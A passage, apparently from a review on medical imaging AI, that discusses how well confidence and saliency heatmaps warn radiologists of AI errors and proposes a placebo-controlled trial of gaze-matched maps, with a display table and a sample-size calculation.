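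Confidence was the best warning of errors in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, but its AUCs were only about 0.61 to 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of a model's reports lowered the share of false alarms by 6 to 14 percentage points, which still left many. If a model were confidently wrong at a new hospital, its errors would fall in the zone that radiologists are told to trust. A hospital therefore needs to check the zones on its own patients, and adjust them if necessary, before relying on them. It isn't obvious what a hospital could adjust to make a heatmap more trustworthy.

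### A trial of gaze-matched maps

None of these studies compared maps that match expert gaze with maps that don't. A trial would have to separate the effect of the map from that of the AI's answer, because answers can help without a map. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers' accuracy was 82% when AI had filled in a draft report, 77% when they wrote free text, and 74% when they filled in a form themselves.

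Research on brain aneurysms shows how to make the comparison. In *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a placebo AI that found almost no aneurysms but raised about as many false alarms as the real one. Twenty-eight radiologists used both in random order without knowing which was which. Their sensitivity was 20.7 points higher with the real AI. The placebo lowered it by only 2.6 points compared with reading alone. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* is the protocol for a randomised patient trial that uses the same kind of placebo.

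For saliency maps, the placebo could be a real answer with somebody else's map. Developers would train one model with gaze and one without, and use only the scans on which both give the same answer. Every reader would then get the same advice, with one of these beside it:

| Display | What the gaze-matched map would be tested for |
|---|---|
| No map | Whether it is worth showing at all |
| Map from the model trained without gaze | Whether matching gaze adds anything |
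| Gaze-matched map from another patient with the same reported finding | Whether this patient's map matters, or any convincing map would do |
| Reliability zone | Whether a map is better than a statement of confidence |
| Gaze-matched map of this patient | |

The main outcome should be the share of the AI's wrong answers that readers overrule, reported next to the share of its right answers they overrule. Combining the two into one figure would hide readers like the one who copied the boxes.

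Such a trial would need to be large. The number of readings of wrong answers required for each display is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of errors that readers catch with the two displays, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, $n$ is about 385. If the AI is wrong about one scan in ten, that means 3,850 readings per display, and more in practice because readings by the same person tend to resemble each other.

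The AI's error rate in the test should be close to its rate in the clinic, even though packing the test with errors would save effort. Readers who meet an error every few minutes may become suspicious in a way that they wouldn't in a clinic, where long runs of correct answers build trust. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. The order of the displays should also be random, which it wasn't in the Emory, melanoma and British mammography studies.

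The scans should also include some on which the model responds to the wrong feature in the right place, such as a chest drain with no collapsed lung. A gaze-matched map is most likely to hide these errors, so the trial should report their results separately. Eye tracking during the trial would show whether readers who missed an error had looked at the map, the finding, or neither.
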